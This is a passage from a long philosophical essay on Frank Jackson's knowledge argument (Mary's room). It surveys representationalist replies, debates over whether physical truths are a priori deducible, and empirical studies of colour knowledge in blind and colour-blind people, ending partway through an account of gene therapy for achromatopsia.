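3. They are immediate. Someone who reads about a red ball has to represent marks on paper first. Immediacy can also come with practice. A person who explores a hole with a stick starts by working from the feel of the stick in her hand, and ends up directly feeling the shape of what is down there.
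4. They represent things as affecting the perceiver. People hear a sound as coming from behind them, for instance, and feel an object as touching them.
5. They have a special role in changing beliefs. What a person believes after an experience depends on the experience together with what she believed before. Someone who knows that two lines are equal won't change her mind because an illusion makes one look longer.

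If a state has these features, Jackson says, "we get the phenomenology for free". He compares this to reading about a winning goal and trying to picture it. The reader has to add details the text leaves out, such as the scorer's size, the colour of the shirt and where on the field it happens, and she can't picture one without the others. The more she succeeds, the more her image has a feel.

But the reader is already using her visual imagination to add the details, so the example doesn't show that richness produces the feel. A brief twinge also seems to have a feel, though it is much less rich than a visual scene. And seeing red and seeing green share all five features, so the difference in how they feel has to come from what they represent.

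On Jackson's account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state when she leaves her room. If she thinks she has discovered a new property, she is making the dualist's mistake. Since there is no special quality for her to get to know, knowing what it is like to see red must concern her new state. The obvious candidates are the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine that state. Jackson therefore ends up agreeing with Lewis and Nemirow, although he "cannot see how we could have known they were right" without representationalism.

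Defenders of the knowledge argument usually object that Mary learns that seeing red is like *this*. Jackson replies that there is nothing suitable for "this" to refer to. This reply seems too quick, because he agrees that people who see red are in states that represent things in the same way. Mary could be referring to a state of that kind. A physicalist could then say that she is thinking about a fact she already knew through a new concept.

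Jackson rejects that view too. In *Physicalism and the A Priori* (2019), he argues that the point of having a concept is to know what it takes for something to fall under it. Lecturers teach students the concept of a carbon sink so that they can form sensible opinions about which things are carbon sinks. A concept of an experience would be a strange concept if people could have it without knowing which property it refers to.

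### Representing red as other people do

Alter thinks the problem survives in a new form. In *Does Representationalism Undermine the Knowledge Argument?* (2006), his central claim is that "the physicalist must still face a representationalist version of the Mary challenge". Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* quotes this line. Suppose that how an experience feels is entirely a matter of how it represents things, and that Mary knows every physical fact about how people's brains represent tomatoes. It still seems that on her release she will learn what it is like to represent a tomato as red in the way people do when they see one.

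Calling the redness an illusion doesn't help much. Even if no tomato has ever had this property, other people's experiences still represent tomatoes as having it, and Mary wouldn't know everything about those people until she found out which property it is. Similarly, a traveller who had never heard of fairies wouldn't know everything about the people who believe in them until she found out what they believe in. Someone could describe a fairy to her in ordinary words, but if the redness has no place in physics, it is hard to see how Mary could learn about it from her physics books.

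Jackson answers that physical facts can explain representation. A fuel gauge shows how much fuel is left because its pointer moves with the fuel level. Philosophers have tried to explain mental representation in a similar way, by looking at what mental states vary with, what causes them and what evolution selected them to do. Mary could learn all of that in her room. Jackson admits that it won't be easy to say exactly what seeing red represents, but he sees no reason to think that she couldn't deduce it. He also admits to a lingering feeling that nobody could derive redness from a physical description, which he blames on the old confusion between represented and actual properties.

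This doesn't really answer the restated argument, which is about represented properties from the start and so doesn't involve that confusion. Jackson still needs to show how Mary could use facts about causes and evolution to work out what other people's experiences represent.

Robinson also examined the possible forms of a representational theory of perception and concluded that none helps the physicalist. In *Does Representationalism Offer a Reply to the Knowledge Argument?* (2024), Jackson agrees with Alter that physicalists should think truths about experience can be deduced a priori from the physical truths, but argues that Alter is wrong to reject his reply.

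### Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays

Jackson told Garvey that a physicalist who accepts representationalism can say either that red things have a physical property that Mary already knew about, perhaps under another name, or that experience represents them falsely. "On Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays I go for the illusion view," he said. On the other days, he thinks that when a tomato looks red, the experience represents it as similar to some things and different from others. For example, it represents the tomato as strikingly like blood, unlike the sky, and closer to pink things than to black ones. He thinks it is mostly a question for physics whether the surfaces of things have properties related in this way.

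The view about similarities answers Alter more clearly than the illusion view does. Mary could have learned about all the similarities while still in her room, so she would already have known what other people's experiences represent. But defenders of the structure and dynamics argument will reply that she could know all the similarities and still wonder what red looks like.

More recently, Jackson has brought the two options closer together. In *Physicalism and the A Priori* he compares colour with pain in a phantom limb, where a patient seems to be aware of a pain in the place where her foot used to be. He says that, strictly speaking, nothing has the property that red things look to have. But in a note he softens this, accepting that things plausibly have properties with the right similarities and differences. The illusion is only that these properties are *revealed* to people when they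 see colours. This is easier to believe than that nothing is red. It also means that Mary's sense of discovery depends on the illusion on either option.

He has also qualified his agreement with Lewis and Nemirow. Some people with brain damage can't see things move. They still know what motion is, since they know that a moving thing is in different places at different times. Jackson thinks they lack an ability, and their case doesn't tempt anyone to give up physicalism. Seeing red is different because it seems to make people aware of a new sort of property. He now says the ability reply "falls short" here, and he uses the illusion to explain the difference. In *The Knowledge Argument Meets Representationalism about Colour Experience*, he argues more generally that a satisfying reply must be based on a plausible view of the new experiences. He compares these experiences to seeing colour films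 after black-and-white ones.

Jackson's account is much less developed for experiences other than seeing colour. Garvey asks what a pang of regret could represent. A defender of the knowledge argument could concede everything Jackson says about colour and, as Mørch does, tell the story about pain instead.

Jackson still thinks, as he did when he was a dualist, that humans are like the sea slugs: we may be unable to know about many of the world's properties, because those properties never mattered for our survival. He now adds that they don't matter for minds either, a position he calls "Kantian physicalism". On his view, if a world were physically identical to ours but had a different hidden nature, an operation without anaesthetic would hurt just as much there. Russellian monists such as Alter disagree, because they think those hidden properties are what experience is made of.

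## Must every physical fact be deducible and learnable from books?

Jackson's argument assumes that if physicalism is true, every truth about the world can be deduced a priori from the physical truths. He kept this assumption when he became a physicalist, but many physicalists reject it. Others question a further assumption of the argument, that Mary's lessons could teach her every physical fact.

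### From H2O to water

Physicalists who reject deducibility often point to water. If H2O covers most of the planet, then water must too, but nobody could get from the first claim to the second by reasoning alone. Jackson replied in 1995 that this is only because the claim about H2O leaves out so much of the physical story. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he added a premise:

1. H2O covers most of the planet.
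2. H2O plays the water role, which means that it fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little or no taste, is what people call "water", and so on.
3. So water covers most of the planet.

Jackson thought that a rich enough account of H2O lets anyone who understands the word "water" deduce the facts about water without doing an experiment. If physicalism is true, he reasoned, a rich enough account of the physical world should likewise let people deduce the facts about minds.

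Jackson held this view both before and after he changed his mind about physicalism. Byrne is slightly unsure whether the 1982 paper already relied on it, because Jackson says there that beauty might depend on natural qualities without being reducible to them. But in *Mind and Illusion* Jackson uses the assumption to test physicalist replies to his old argument. A good reply, he says, must show how someone might deduce the nature of colour experience from the physical facts. He thinks representationalism passes this test.

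### Temperature and "bare physicalism"

Jackson gives a second example from the physics of gases. If you know how fast a liquid's molecules are moving and how strongly they attract each other, you can work out when they will escape, and so when the liquid will boil. Scientists identified temperature in gases by similar reasoning:

1. Temperature in gases is whatever makes them feel hot and behave in certain ways.
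2. The average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules, which is their energy of motion, does this.
3. So temperature in gases is average molecular kinetic energy.

Experiments established step 2, but Jackson thinks people know step 1 just by having the concept of temperature. Some philosophers deny this. He answers that without step 1 we would have no reason to prefer the conclusion to a rival one, that gases have no temperature and molecular energy does everything people used to attribute to temperature. His opponents sometimes say that identities need no explanation. Jackson doubts that, but he points out that identities would still need justification even if they needed no explanation.

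He then generalises the argument by considering what he calls "bare physicalism", the hypothesis that the world is exactly as the physical account requires and that nothing is true of it except what follows a priori from that account. The hypothesis is simple, and physicalists believe that the physical facts explain all the evidence anyone has, so he concludes that they have no reason to believe in any truths beyond it. An opponent may reply that physical facts necessitate further truths about experience, which would make bare physicalism impossible. Jackson answers that nobody could know this. People who think that God exists necessarily still have to give reasons for believing in God.

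He doesn't mean that anyone could carry out the deductions. Nobody could calculate the universe's centre of gravity from the mass and position of every part, but those masses and positions still determine it.

The argument works well for gases but less well for pain. People believe they are in pain because they feel it, not because pain best explains something else. If pain is a brain state, this evidence is physical, even if nobody could deduce from a description of the brain that the state hurts. A physicalist can therefore have a reason to believe a truth that bare physicalism leaves out. Jackson would say that evidence can support only what people could in principle infer from the physical facts, but his opponents deny this.

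### Whether anyone could deduce the facts about water

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argue that the lack of a physical or functional analysis of consciousness doesn't rule out a physical explanation of it. Their main argument is that the truths of microphysics don't a priori entail truths about water or life either, although science explains both. If they are right, our inability to deduce what red looks like is no special problem for physicalism.

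Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that truths about water do follow a priori, given enough information. Their starting information has four parts:

- All the truths of microphysics, including its laws.
- A statement that the world contains nothing more than the rest of the information requires. Without this, a person couldn't rule out angels.
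- A "you are here" marker. Some distant planet might have oceans of a different liquid that looks just like water, and an objective map of the universe wouldn't tell people which of the two planets is theirs.
- All the truths about what everyone's experiences are like.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that someone who gave up all her beliefs about the world and was then told all this could work out the shape, make-up and movements of everything around her, and how it would look to people. From there she could tell which things are water and which are alive. She would have to think hard, but she wouldn't need any further observations.

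According to Chalmers and Jackson, deductions of this kind don't require definitions, so she wouldn't need a definition of water in the language of microphysics, which nobody has. They use an example from the literature on knowledge. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell just by thinking about the case that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, even though four decades of work had failed to produce a definition of knowledge that most philosophers accept.

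This is a good reply to the demand for definitions, but the fourth part of the starting information, the truths about experience, limits what Chalmers and Jackson can conclude. They include these truths because whether something is hot or red may depend on the experiences it causes, and "looks clear" is itself part of the water role. They take no position on whether anyone could deduce the truths about experience from the rest. Their argument therefore implies that either the physical truths (with the marker and the "nothing more" statement) entail all these other truths, or the deduction fails only because of experience. Either way, the comparison with water doesn't help physicalists who say that brain states necessitate experiences that nobody can deduce from them.

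Moran's *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument* (2023) uses a possible counterexample, from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, to the claim that every physical fact is deducible. When two hydrogen atoms bond with an oxygen atom, most people think there is also a fourth thing, the molecule. A "nihilist" about composition thinks there are only the three atoms. Schaffer argues that the nihilist's view is consistent even if it is false, so nobody could refute it just by reasoning from the facts about the atoms. The same applies to a living thing and its atoms. If he is right, people can't deduce even the facts of chemistry and biology from basic physics.

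Chalmers and Jackson thought that no ordinary claim about water could be false if all the facts about structure, behaviour and appearance stayed the same. The nihilist may have found a counterexample. But a chemist who can't decide whether atoms make up a further thing can still predict everything the water will do. Mary's ignorance seems different, because she doesn't know what other people's experiences are like. Schaffer's example may show that physicalists shouldn't require every truth to be deducible, but it doesn't help explain why Mary can't deduce what those experiences are like.

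A better counterexample would be an ordinary fact, unrelated to experience, that someone with all this information and every relevant concept still couldn't work out. It would also have to be about more than how to count objects. Such a fact would show that physicalism doesn't require deducibility. If philosophers keep looking and don't find one, experience will look like the only exception, and physicalists will have to explain why it is one. Those who appeal to phenomenal concepts are trying to do that.

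### The monkey and the peanuts

Even if the truths about experience are deducible, Mary may not be able to deduce them. Byrne imagines a monkey who is a brilliant logician and knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. Mathematicians have proved that a repeating flat pattern, such as wallpaper, can be symmetrical in exactly seventeen ways. So it follows a priori that there are as many peanuts as kinds of symmetry. The monkey can't work this out, because he has no concept of a symmetry group.

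Mary may be in the same position. Jackson's argument needs the premise that, if physicalism is true, she can at least *think* every truth about colour experience in her room. Byrne considers relying on this premise a fatal flaw. When Mary sees a rose, we can imagine her saying "I never thought of that" as naturally as "I never knew that." A physicalist who is convinced that she learns something can therefore say that she lacked a concept, and physicalism doesn't imply that people in black-and-white rooms have every concept.

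Chalmers and Stoljar have tried to repair the argument by letting Mary see red while she is still in her room. She can now wonder whether a Martian has *this* experience, but it seems she couldn't deduce the answer from a complete physical description of the Martian. Byrne objects that this is no longer the knowledge argument. To say that Mary couldn't deduce the answer is to say that she can coherently conceive of the Martian having all its physical features but not the experience, which is where the zombie argument starts.

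Byrne is right that the repaired argument depends on the same claim as the zombie argument, and Jackson had wanted to avoid that claim. But the repair shows that the missing concept can't be the only thing keeping Mary from deducing what other people experience. Anyone who believes the truths about experience are deducible still has to explain how Mary could deduce them once she had the concept.

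### What lessons can teach

Jackson also assumed that Mary's books and lectures could teach her every physical fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alter pointed out in 1998 that this is a separate premise and that nobody had established it. Jackson's main support for it in 1982 was his joke about the Open University, and Moran notes that this isn't enough. Even if broadcasters can teach physics in black and white, the physics they teach may not include every physical fact.

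According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Owen Flanagan distinguished two kinds of physicalism in 1992. *Metaphysical* physicalism holds that there are no non-physical things, properties, relations or facts. *Linguistic* physicalism holds that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. Flanagan thought that Mary's story might refute linguistic physicalism, but that it does not count against metaphysical physicalism.

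Some philosophers held a linguistic version of physicalism. In *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, Crane quotes Rudolf Carnap, who defined physicalism in the early 1930s as the thesis that every sentence is translatable into physical language. If Mary learns a truth that no sentence in physical language expresses, her story is a serious problem for Carnap. Physicalists today usually make a claim about what exists instead. Crane thinks Jackson was wrong to say that if physicalism is true, Mary knows all there is to know.

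Crane also argues that Mary's room doesn't separate physical facts from non-physical ones, since, as Lewis observed, no lessons of any kind would teach her what red looks like. Lessons in a dualist science of irreducibly mental properties wouldn't help either. In her room she can learn only what Crane calls "book-learning", which doesn't require any specific kind of experience. He thinks physicalists and dualists can both accept that book-learning doesn't cover every truth.

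Crane describes two further premises, either of which could lead from Mary's story to dualism. One, which Goff accepts, is that having an experience reveals its entire nature. The other is that physical science can express the *entire* nature of every physical thing. Crane finds a version of this second premise, without the word "entire", in Howard Robinson's 2016 statement of the argument. If physics expresses only part of an experience's nature, the experience could be wholly physical and still have an aspect that Mary's books left out.

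Defenders of the knowledge argument have a reason to accept the premise about physical science. If Alter is right that physical truths are all structural, words and mathematics can convey them, and a good enough textbook could contain them all. But this reasoning holds only if "physical" means "the sort of thing physics describes". Flanagan and Crane use the word for whatever physical things are like, whether or not physics describes it.

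### Narrowly and broadly physical facts

Moran tries to explain how Mary could learn a new fact that is physical but not part of basic physics. His explanation uses grounding, where one fact grounds another if the second holds *in virtue of* the first. For example, a party is going on in virtue of the fact that people are revelling. Moran calls the facts of basic physics narrowly physical, and he calls a fact broadly physical if narrowly physical facts fully ground it. He thinks that what red experiences are like is a broadly physical fact, and that Mary didn't know it even though she knew every narrowly physical fact.

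Dualists can't deny that a fact about experience is physical just because basic physics leaves it out, since basic physics leaves out facts about digestion too. Moran argues that biological facts count as physical because narrowly physical facts ground them, and that facts about experience can count as physical for the same reason. He doesn't think it is enough for the narrowly physical facts to necessitate the facts about experience. G. E. Moore held that a thing's natural properties fix whether it is good, but that goodness isn't a natural property. A dualist could similarly hold that brain states fix which experiences people have, but that experiences aren't physical. Moran thinks grounding rules this out, because a grounded fact in some sense *consists in* the facts that ground it.

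The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chalmers's reply to proposals like this. He suggests using "physical" only for the facts of microphysics, or of a few listed sciences, and then asking whether those facts necessitate the facts about experience. If they don't, physicalism is false, whatever else people call physical. This reply is fair, and it returns the dispute to deducibility. Moran needs the narrowly physical facts to ground a fact that Mary can't deduce from them.

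Moran accepts this. He thinks Mary lacked the concept of the experience, and probably also the laws that specify which physical facts ground which experiences. He also doesn't think explanations always have to allow deduction. Someone turning on the heating can explain why a radiator is hot, although nobody could have deduced the heat from the turning of a switch by reasoning alone.

Property dualists, however, also believe in laws that link brain states to experiences. Moran can say that his laws are different because they describe what an experience consists in, while the dualist's describe what a brain state produces. But Mary would find both kinds of law equally informative, so her story gives no reason to prefer his.

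The Blog of the APA's *Comment on Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) discusses a related objection from Blaesi. In clear cases of grounding, the nature of the grounded thing helps to explain why it is grounded as it is. For instance, part of being a set is depending on its members. But nothing about the nature of consciousness seems to explain why physical facts should ground it. Moran admits that nobody can define experience in physical terms. He replies that nobody can define moral facts in terms of the facts that ground them either, yet the grounding is intelligible in those cases. This reply is not very reassuring, since philosophers like Moore take moral facts to be non-natural.

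### Physicalism and objectivism

If some physical facts can't be taught through lessons, Mary's story may refute what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls objectivism, rather than physicalism. Objectivists believe that people could understand a complete description of the world without any specific type of experience. Howell thinks Mary's story shows that they are wrong.

Physicalism is about what exists, and objectivism is about what people need to understand it, so a person can accept either without the other. Dennett accepts both. Howell accepts physicalism but not objectivism, and Jesper Kallestrup and Crane have also argued that physicalism doesn't require objectivism. Someone who believed that Churchland's ectoplasm explains the mind could accept objectivism but not physicalism.

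Crane, who isn't a physicalist, thinks physicalists can say that experiences have a special feature, which is that nobody can know what they are like without having had them. He mentions a remark attributed to Einstein, that science can't give you the taste of chicken soup. This reply makes physicalism consistent with Mary's discovery, but it doesn't explain why experiences have this feature when other physical states, such as the state of Mark's pancreas, don't. Moran avoids saying that experience is the only way to learn such facts, because of cases like Swamp Mary's. He needs only the weaker claim that in Jackson's story Mary was in no position to know them.

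Sam Coleman uses Fred's extra colour to argue that physicalists needn't give up objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2022 he distinguished two senses of "objective". In the weaker sense, a property is objective if any creature with good enough senses and intelligence could in principle understand it. In the stronger sense, it is objective only if a creature could understand it without having any specific kind of experience. Coleman thinks Fred's colour shows that a property can be objective in only the weaker sense, and that physicalism requires only that sense.

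Someone who receives Fred's optical system can find out what the extra colour is like, so the colour isn't private to Fred. But this is a very weak sense of objectivity, because everyone who learns about the colour this way needs a visual system like his. Nagel had said that people with *different* perceptual systems can understand physical facts, as when sighted and blind physicists both understand lightning. Coleman's distinction shows that a physicalist can keep one kind of objectivity, but it isn't the kind that made physical facts seem special to Nagel.

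### Whether such a fact is still physical

If a physical fact needn't be expressible in the physical sciences, it is hard to say what makes it physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for Flanagan and Alter. Moran answers that a fact is physical if it is one of the fundamental facts that physics describes or is grounded in such facts. This definition gives "physical" a clear meaning without requiring that every physical fact be teachable. It is reasonable, but it can't settle whether what Mary learns is physical, because dualists deny that what she learns is grounded in physical facts.

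The physical is also hard to define. Hempel's dilemma, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that we shouldn't define the physical by today's physics, which scientists will revise, but nobody knows what ideal physics will include. If ideal physics had to cover everything fundamental, even fundamental experiences would count as physical, and physicalism could hardly be false. Chalmers and Jackson avoid this by stipulating that anything both mental and fundamental isn't part of physics.

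In a paper that Byrne discusses, Stoljar counts the properties underlying those that physics describes as physical too, as some Russellian monists do. On this view, Mary didn't know every physical fact, because her books left those properties out. Byrne replies that these hidden properties seem no less mental than physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if consciousness, or something it is made from, is as fundamental as mass and charge, the knowledge argument has established most of what its defenders wanted, even if people call the result physicalism.

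A physical fact that had nothing to do with experience, but that no lesson could teach, would count strongly against the assumption that lessons can teach every physical fact. John's discovery that he is in Amsterdam isn't a good example, because most philosophers would say that he learns no new fact. Facts about the properties behind mass and charge might be examples, but Russellian monists think experience is made of those properties. If the only examples involve experience, physicalists can still say that lessons can't teach every physical fact. But they will need an independent reason to call the facts about experience physical, such as the causal considerations that changed Jackson's mind.

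## What people can learn about an experience without having it

No experiment can recreate Mary's position, because nobody knows everything physical about colour vision. But people know something about many experiences they have never had, and researchers can measure how much. If people who have never seen red can't work out what it looks like, Mary still might, because she knows all the physical facts. But if people learn from a description something that philosophers thought no description could teach, those philosophers were wrong about what descriptions can teach.

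### The missing shade of blue

David Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier experience, so nobody can form an idea of a colour or a taste they haven't experienced. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he described an exception. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. Someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, and he notices that two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest do. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination, but that the case was too unusual to justify changing the principle.

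If Hume is right, this man knows what the shade looks like before he has seen it. He has imagined it, whereas Conee's Martha could imagine cherry red but hadn't yet done so. The only description he needs is that the shade lies between two others, a fact about how colours relate to each other. Mary's books contain that fact too, but she has seen no blues to apply it to. She has seen only black, white and grey, so she could fill in only other greys this way.

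This is why philosophers usually say that a person gets a phenomenal concept by having the experience or one suitably like it. It isn't clear how alike the two experiences have to be. Someone who had seen orange and purple but never red might manage to imagine red, since both colours look reddish. If so, Mary might need to see only a few colours to learn, with the help of her books, what all the others look like. The learning claim would still stand, because Jackson's Mary starts with no colours. But the part of colour experience that books can't teach may be smaller than the number of shades suggests.

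### War stories and bubble-gum ice cream

Broad thought that his archangel could find out how ammonia smells only by smelling it or if "someone told him so", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. It is hard to see what anyone could tell him that would help. Hearing that ammonia smells a bit like hair dye would help a human who had smelled hair dye, but an archangel who had never smelled anything would learn only that the two smells are similar.

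The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they can't learn in any other way. Her version of Mary is an ordinary person who has never seen colour and doesn't know all of science. Paul's other examples include tasting the strong-smelling fruit durian and having a first child. She concludes that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them, because they can't know this in advance.

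But people often try to find out in advance. They read books such as Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently to learn what war is like. Yuri Cath started from this puzzle in a 2019 paper on testimony. His solution depends on the idea that knowing what an experience is like can come in degrees. A reader who has been frightened, exhausted and bereaved can combine these memories as the author directs to get a partial idea of combat. Paul may be right that full knowledge requires the experience, but someone making a decision may not need full knowledge.

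Cath points out that before you taste goody gumdrops, a New Zealand ice cream, you can know that it is partly like ice cream in general and partly like bubble gum. This partial knowledge leaves out the taste itself, which you can usually bring to mind once you have eaten some. Partial knowledge depends on honest informants. Cath's hypothetical American, Eric, imagines Vegemite as sweet and rather like liquorice because his Australian friends enjoy misleading him.

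Cath's argument works well against Paul's example of parenthood, because most adults are familiar with tiredness, worry and love, even if a parent's love for a child turns out to be different from other kinds. It is much weaker in Mary's case, because descriptions of this sort tell people which familiar experiences to combine, and she has never seen any hue. She may know more truths about red than anyone who has seen it, but if her knowledge of what red is like depends on how closely she can imagine it, she has very little of that knowledge.

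### What people born blind know about colour

Feigl asked what a sighted person knows that someone blind from birth can't know. Paul Meehl replied in 1966 by imagining two people with complete knowledge of neurophysiology, one of them blind from birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it as intuitive that the blind person wouldn't know what red looks like.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke made the much stronger claim that no explanation would enable a blind person to understand light and colour at all. Such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think that "yellow" refers to their texture.

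Blind people can learn a lot about colour, contrary to what Locke thought. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a four-year-old blind from birth, knew that physical things have colours and thoughts do not, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Many blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age even share the common feeling that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

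Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this kind of knowledge in more detail. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people online. Participants read animal names, in Braille or print, and did several tasks. In one, they sorted 30 animals into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how the blind and sighted groups sorted the animals. They also scored how easily the sighted participants put each feature into words, with higher scores when their descriptions of the piles were short and matched each other's.

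| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sortings | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest of the three features to describe. This is evidence against the idea that blind people learn how animals look mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, because they should then have done best on colour. The sighted participants consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. The blind group's piles showed no such pattern, and every blind participant's colour sorting differed detectably from the sighted group's.

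Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants, which is a sensible conclusion if you know that sharks are fish. (Sharks do have scales, but very fine ones.) Nearly a third of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This method doesn't work for colour, because you can't work out that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

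Locke's writings suggest another explanation, which the researchers couldn't completely rule out. A blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect the word "round" with things she has touched. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" with a memory of the colour, but a blind person can connect it only with other words. This may be partly why blind people find facts about colour harder to remember, even if Locke was wrong to think that they can't understand colour.

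*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments on whether blind people understand *why* things have the colours they do. The participants were 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. In the first experiment, they named a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match.

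The second experiment used invented objects that nobody could have heard about. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people used green gems called "Enly" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpa" to spray chemicals in their homes. They then guessed whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour as the first. Blind and sighted people again reasoned similarly.

In the third experiment, participants explained why various objects have their colours. About a third of each group said that natural things are just that way, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. Even blind people who got a colour wrong could give a good explanation. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of people who thought polar bears were black and explained that the colour helps the bears absorb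 heat and stay warm.

Bedny concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it. This is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected. Blind people often don't know that bananas are yellow, which a book could tell them, but they understand what colours are for and when they vary.

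These experiments don't test whether blind participants know what yellow looks like. Mary would get every answer right while still in her room, and both dualists and physicalists would expect her to. Someone who agrees with Dennett might fairly say that Locke's mistake should make people less confident about what description can't teach. But his mistake was to underestimate how much people can learn about the relations between colours and about their causes, and Jackson already assumed that Mary knows all of that.

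### Where the brain keeps such knowledge

*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020), from Yanchao Bi's group in Beijing, compared how the brain stores knowledge about colour in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early childhood. In both groups, a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge about the colours of objects. Activity in the visual cortex reflected this knowledge only in the sighted group. The researchers concluded that people have at least two kinds of knowledge about visible qualities, one from the senses and the other from language and reasoning.

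What sighted people learn about colour by seeing normally agrees with what they learn from others, but the two can differ in people who are colour-blind. In *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) studied 14 people with red-green colour blindness and 21 with normal colour vision. Everyone arranged 14 fruits and vegetables by similarity of colour twice, once using scrambled pictures that showed only the colours and once using the names. The two arrangements were very similar for people with normal colour vision (a correlation of 0.81) but much less so for colour-blind people (0.46), presumably because they had learned from others that some things differ in colour more than they appear to.

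The participants then judged colour similarities in a scanner while looking at grey pictures of the same foods. In brain regions involved in seeing colour, the colour-blind group's activity matched the arrangement they had made from names, not the one from colours. So what people hear about colours can affect brain regions they use to see colour. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025), also by Bi's group, compared 33 stroke patients with 35 healthy people and reported that the visual cortex needs a connection to the language system to represent this kind of knowledge.

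These results fit Churchland's guess that stored sentences are only one of the brain's many kinds of representation. When Mary sees a tomato, her visual cortex presumably starts to represent red in a way that her reading had not made possible. But dualists would expect this too, since they agree that new experiences come with changes in the brain. The scans can't settle whether the new representation gives her a new fact or only a new way of representing an old one. They also concern a different sort of knowledge, such as the usual colour of a rose, which Mary had from the start.

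### Knut Nordby

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, was the real person most like Mary before her release. He was born with achromatopsia, or total colour blindness. His cones, the retinal cells for daylight and colour vision, didn't work. He relied on his rods, the cells for dim light, so he saw the world in shades of grey and found ordinary daylight dazzling.

In a personal account published in 1990, he wrote that he had a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colours and of the eye's colour receptors, but none of it helped him understand "the true nature of colours". He had also learned from the history of art what people have taken colours to mean and how they have used them, but that didn't help either.

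Nordby's account is better evidence than the survey in which most Americans said that Mary wouldn't know what red is like, because he was describing his own situation. It shows that someone can know a great deal about colour vision, and think hard about it for years, without in his own judgement getting any closer to knowing what colours look like. If learning more science revealed what red looks like, a professional might have expected to make at least a little progress.

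But Nordby knew only the science of his time, which was far from a complete account of the physical facts. Dennett would say that people who think they are imagining Mary are really imagining someone with this kind of limited knowledge. Nordby's failure is also less surprising because his visual system had probably never processed signals about colour, whereas Mary's, like RoboMary's hardware, can handle it. Perhaps someone with Nordby's knowledge and a normal visual system could have done better.

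His case doesn't test the learning claim directly either, because he never came to see colours. He believed there was something about colour he didn't understand, but he couldn't compare his knowledge before and after seeing it. He also couldn't tell whether he was missing a fact or an ability.

### A bedspread with glowing flowers

Some people with achromatopsia, Nordby's condition, have since had treatment that lets them detect colour. Many cases come from a fault in a single gene, and surgeons can deliver a working copy to the retina. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied three adults and a seven-year-old child who had each had one eye treated. The researchers could therefore compare each patient's treated and untreated eyes.

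Standard tests had found no sign of colour vision. Then a woman who had noticed no improvement in the months since her treatment sent Ayelet McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers on it. As DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, tells the story, the patient wrote that it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was. McKyton told her it was red. Other patients also said that red things looked different from before, so the team designed three new tests:

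1. Patients judged how light or dark various colours looked. The adults' two eyes gave similar results, which fitted what someone would see using only rods. For the child, red looked lighter with the treated eye.
2. Patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of different brightness, so that brightness couldn't give the answer away. They could find it only with the treated eye. Two of them detected only red, one detected red and yellow, and one detected red, yellow and cyan.
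3. Patients searched for a red circle among grey ones. People with normal colour vision see it immediately, however many grey circles there are. The patients were slow, and took longer as the number of circles went up.

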